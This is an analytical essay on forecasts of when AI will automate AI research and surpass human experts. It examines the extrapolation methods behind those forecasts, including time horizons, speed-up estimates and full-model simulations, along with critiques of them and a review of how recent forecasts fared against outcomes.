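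Most forecast dates come from extending the growth of a measured quantity to the level that the forecaster thinks a milestone requires. Kurzweil got his dates this way from the price of computing. The quantity and its past growth can be measured, but the forecaster has to assume that the growth will continue and usually has to guess the level.

### Extending the time horizon

Chan and colleagues note that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate, at first doubled about every seven months but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster pace continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will be able to complete tasks that take an expert several months, which is long enough for many AI research projects.

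If $H_0$ is today's horizon, $H^*$ is the length of project that AI has to handle and $d$ is the doubling time, the wait is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the horizon at 80 percent success reached three hours in April 2026. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work, or 167 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 7.4 times to reach it. The table starts from the three-hour measurement and varies the other two inputs.

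| Project length | Doubling every 3 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | September 2027 | September 2028 | September 2029 |
| Three months (500 hours) | February 2028 | May 2029 | August 2030 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | August 2028 | March 2030 | October 2031 |

The forecast date for a three-month project shifts by two and a half years depending on whether the old doubling time or the new one is used. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon in April was only an hour and a half, every date would slip by one doubling time. The forecast therefore depends mainly on whether the pace since 2024 will last, and that pace has held for less than three years.

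Toby Ord makes a different objection, that a system's time horizon could become infinite while its other abilities, such as learning on the job, lag behind. The horizon can be infinite because it is defined as the task length at which success drops to the stated rate, and a system's success might never drop that low.

This makes the dates in the table unreliable in both directions. If the horizon will become infinite by some finite date, it can't keep doubling at a constant rate. Long projects will then come within reach earlier than the dates in the table, but reaching them will also mean less than it seems to.

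### A forecast built on three guesses

The AI Futures Project used to rely on time horizons to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The group now gives time horizons less weight. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) explains that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

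The group's preferred method instead starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers. Call the speed-up $U$, so that $U = 1$ means no help at all. The simplest version of the method assumes that $U - 1$ grows exponentially. If it doubles every $d$ months, the wait for the Automated Coder is

$$d \times \log_2 \frac{U^* - 1}{U_0 - 1}$$

where $U_0$ is the speed-up today and $U^*$ is the speed-up at the milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the milestone. That makes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

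The speed-up at the milestone affects the date least of the three, though it sounds like the hardest to guess. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months. The speed-up today affects the date far more, and in principle someone could measure it. Using 1.04, a figure from a METR study that Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, would move the date to April 2030. Using 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, would move it to September 2027.

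The doubling time also comes mostly from Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, these estimates imply that $U - 1$ doubled every two months. After correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of that period, the forecasters got 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because two researchers he respects had the impression that growth was slower. This is a sensible way to handle poor data, but it makes the date largely a summary of several people's impressions.

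The group also made forecasts from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and he took this as some reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, since he had supplied the guesses for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

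### The November update

The forecasts had already moved once in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November update by Lifland and colleagues concerns two later milestones:

- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
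- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress much. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

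METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change. METR's figures imply AI making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, which even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 percent chance. The group then estimated a new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
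| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much research AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up for each point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff members' reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |

The methods that extend a trend mostly assume that the fast pace of the past year will continue without getting faster, so they don't need an intelligence explosion. Someone who thinks self-improvement will stall could still accept a date in 2027 or 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But the date for AI that beats experts at everything requires a model in which automation speeds up further progress.

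The agreement between the methods is again weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely heavily on data from one company over a short period. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, or METR has overestimated the company's acceleration, the methods will tend to be wrong together.

The last row needs the most caution. The full model is a large set of simulated futures, each with different assumptions. The forecasters kept the futures that matched METR's evidence and discarded the rest. More than 96 percent of the simulations failed that test, so the model itself may be wrong, and there is little reason to trust the few that passed. The forecasters looked for the mistake but couldn't reach a firm conclusion. They also found that the date moves later if the simulations must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, because this implies slower growth from a higher starting point than is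 typical of simulations matched only to the November figure.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate could account for most of this difference. METR's lowest plausible figure for AI's contribution is also about 1.2, so on this evidence Anthropic could have been no further along in October than the forecasters think it was in May.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He worries that people now expect full superintelligence that year when it is only a possibility, though he thinks ignoring that possibility would be a clear mistake. He also points out that under exponential growth, small changes in acceleration can move the date dramatically.

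### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli (2026) writes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that he had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but became less comfortable with them as he thought about their implications.

His main point is that METR studied the automation of AI research, which provides little evidence about what happens afterwards. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that beats experts in every other field, because such AI may need data that can only come from slow work outside the AI companies. METR's report has no evidence on that question, so it shouldn't change the mind of anyone who already held this view. He is right, and his point weakens the 35 to 65 percent forecast much more than the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

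Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model he cites, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI.

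His other argument is a check on what staff say about themselves. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, that would be worth about as much in the same model as having 50 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli suspects that few people there would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the latest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. That implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for each researcher and about 1.1 times for overall progress.

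These answers come from a different company. They count only the gain since GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so they probably understate the total benefit of AI. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger than 1.1. But the same people can apparently give very different answers depending on whether they are asked how much faster they work or what they would trade for it. Forecasts based on how much faster people say they work should have wide margins of error.

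### Patel's argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had argued for more than a year that AI's inability to learn well on the job limited its usefulness. Early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

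AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024, AI systems could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition. In 2025, they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has argued that these systems still show very little sign of asking powerful questions or finding new fields. Patel replies that one solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, whereas an AI company is satisfied if a new training method works.

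He also thinks that many advances in AI come from persistence and from combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. A researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from ideas already available.

This is a good argument that AI can generate and refine research ideas without being a great theorist. It is a weaker argument about how fast the research would go. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but testing an idea about training large models may take thousands of chips and several weeks. Progress in mathematics therefore can't show how much a shortage of experiments would slow AI research.

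One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objected that AI can only improve a score after somebody has defined a good one, and that turning vague goals into scores is most of the work. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that AI research already has good scores. The simplest is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others include how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and whether a system that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

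On the data needed for training, Patel cites a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate it artificially. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too.

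These answers address the automation of AI research better than they address Tadepalli's question. A program can measure prediction error, but Tadepalli questions whether lower error and better video-game scores will lead to expert judgement in fields that have no such score. Patel expects that they will, because past improvements have carried over to many other tasks. The transformer, for example, was designed for translation but also worked for images.

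He also expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. OpenAI released those models a little over six years apart, so progress would have to be about six times as fast as its average over that period. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, and only on well-specified tasks.

### Later dates and slower effects

Erdil's forecast, from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is much longer, with a median of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project's range for a similar achievement before 2028 starts at 35 percent. Both sides therefore see a substantial chance within about two years, although their medians are more than a decade apart. Some of that gap may exist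 because the forecasters are dating different events, since AI could surpass every expert well before it takes over all work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, focus mainly on AI's effects, and argue that the pace of these effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility of automated AI research, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

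This conflicts with any forecast in which a new ability transforms the economy right away, but not with an early date for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could exist inside a company before hospitals, courts or building sites had changed much. An AI company can use a better model in its own research almost at once, so slow institutions elsewhere may not slow the loop much.

### How recent forecasts turned out

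Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they say will happen in six months take six to 18 months.

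| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
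| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Little so far (most forecasters) | Little so far |

Todd's guesses on the first two questions were higher than most but still far too low. He says he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

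Some survey forecasts were accurate rather than too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for a test of hacking. The misses in Todd's table are not independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend can make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue too low together.

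Even so, the record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI's measurable abilities will improve slowly, especially those that assume the trend will soon return to its pace before 2024. The record favours the left-hand column of the time-horizon table. But fast forecasts can be wrong too. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. Good's much earlier guess of 1978 was wrong by decades.

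The record also has little bearing on whether progress will become self-sustaining, because none of the questions in Todd's table covered that. Test scores can rise without self-sustaining progress if companies buy more chips, hire more people or discover a new technique, and all three happened.

*AI 2027* did forecast the feedback itself, with figures for how much AI would speed up AI research. When its forecasters checked the scenario in August 2026, this was one of the measures on which reality was furthest behind. In November, after METR's report, they calculated that reality was five months ahead. The result changed because they had replaced one uncertain estimate of the speed-up with another, not because AI research had changed that much in three months.
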